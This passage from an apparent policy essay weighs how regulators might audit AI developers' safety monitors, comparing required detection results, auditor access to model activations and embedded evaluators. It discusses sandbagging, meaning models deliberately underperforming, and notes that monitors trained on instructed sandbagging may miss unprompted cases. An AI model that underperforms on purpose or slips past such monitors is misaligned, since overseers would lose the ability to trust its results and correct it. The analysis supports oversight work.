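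A required result depends on test cases that are hard to get. Real attackers adapt, so a test set soon stops resembling what they do. The problem is worse for sandbagging, because an auditor needs examples of models known to have underperformed on purpose. At present these mostly come from models that researchers have told to underperform, so a monitor might learn to detect the instruction and still miss a model that underperforms unprompted. A required result would therefore work well for requests for malware or weapons, where auditors need activations least, and badly for misconduct such as sandbagging, which is the main reason to look at activations.

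A regulator could combine the duties. It could set a required result for visible harms and regularly test developers' own monitors. It could require developers to provide activations and run auditors' probes only during investigations, or for models whose written reasoning no longer reveals enough. Auditors would get the access that current evidence supports, and the rules could change if someone shows that probes can catch what text monitors miss.

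### Where current proposals fit

Charnock and colleagues' highest access level includes both activations and full access to the developer's classifiers, but only for one-off evaluations. The EU code relies mainly on testing the developer's own safeguards, with activations available to evaluators "as appropriate". Tlaie and Farrell's "de facto white-box" access would suit an auditor who wanted to run their own probe.

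In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers embed evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development.

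Embedded evaluators would be well placed to test the developer's own monitors because, working inside the company, they could find out which deployments a monitor covers, what happens to its flags and whether the team has checked the threshold since the last update. Access like an employee's could also include activations. But when Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. A law that required embedded evaluators without setting those standards would let each company decide whether the evaluators could run a probe.

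Embedded evaluators also suit only some deployments. Evaluators working at a developer can't see what runs on another company's cloud or on the machines of people who download an open-weight model. At a phone maker, they could examine the software and test results but not users' conversations, which would stay on the phones.

American arrangements are voluntary for now. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although President Trump might not welcome a bill.
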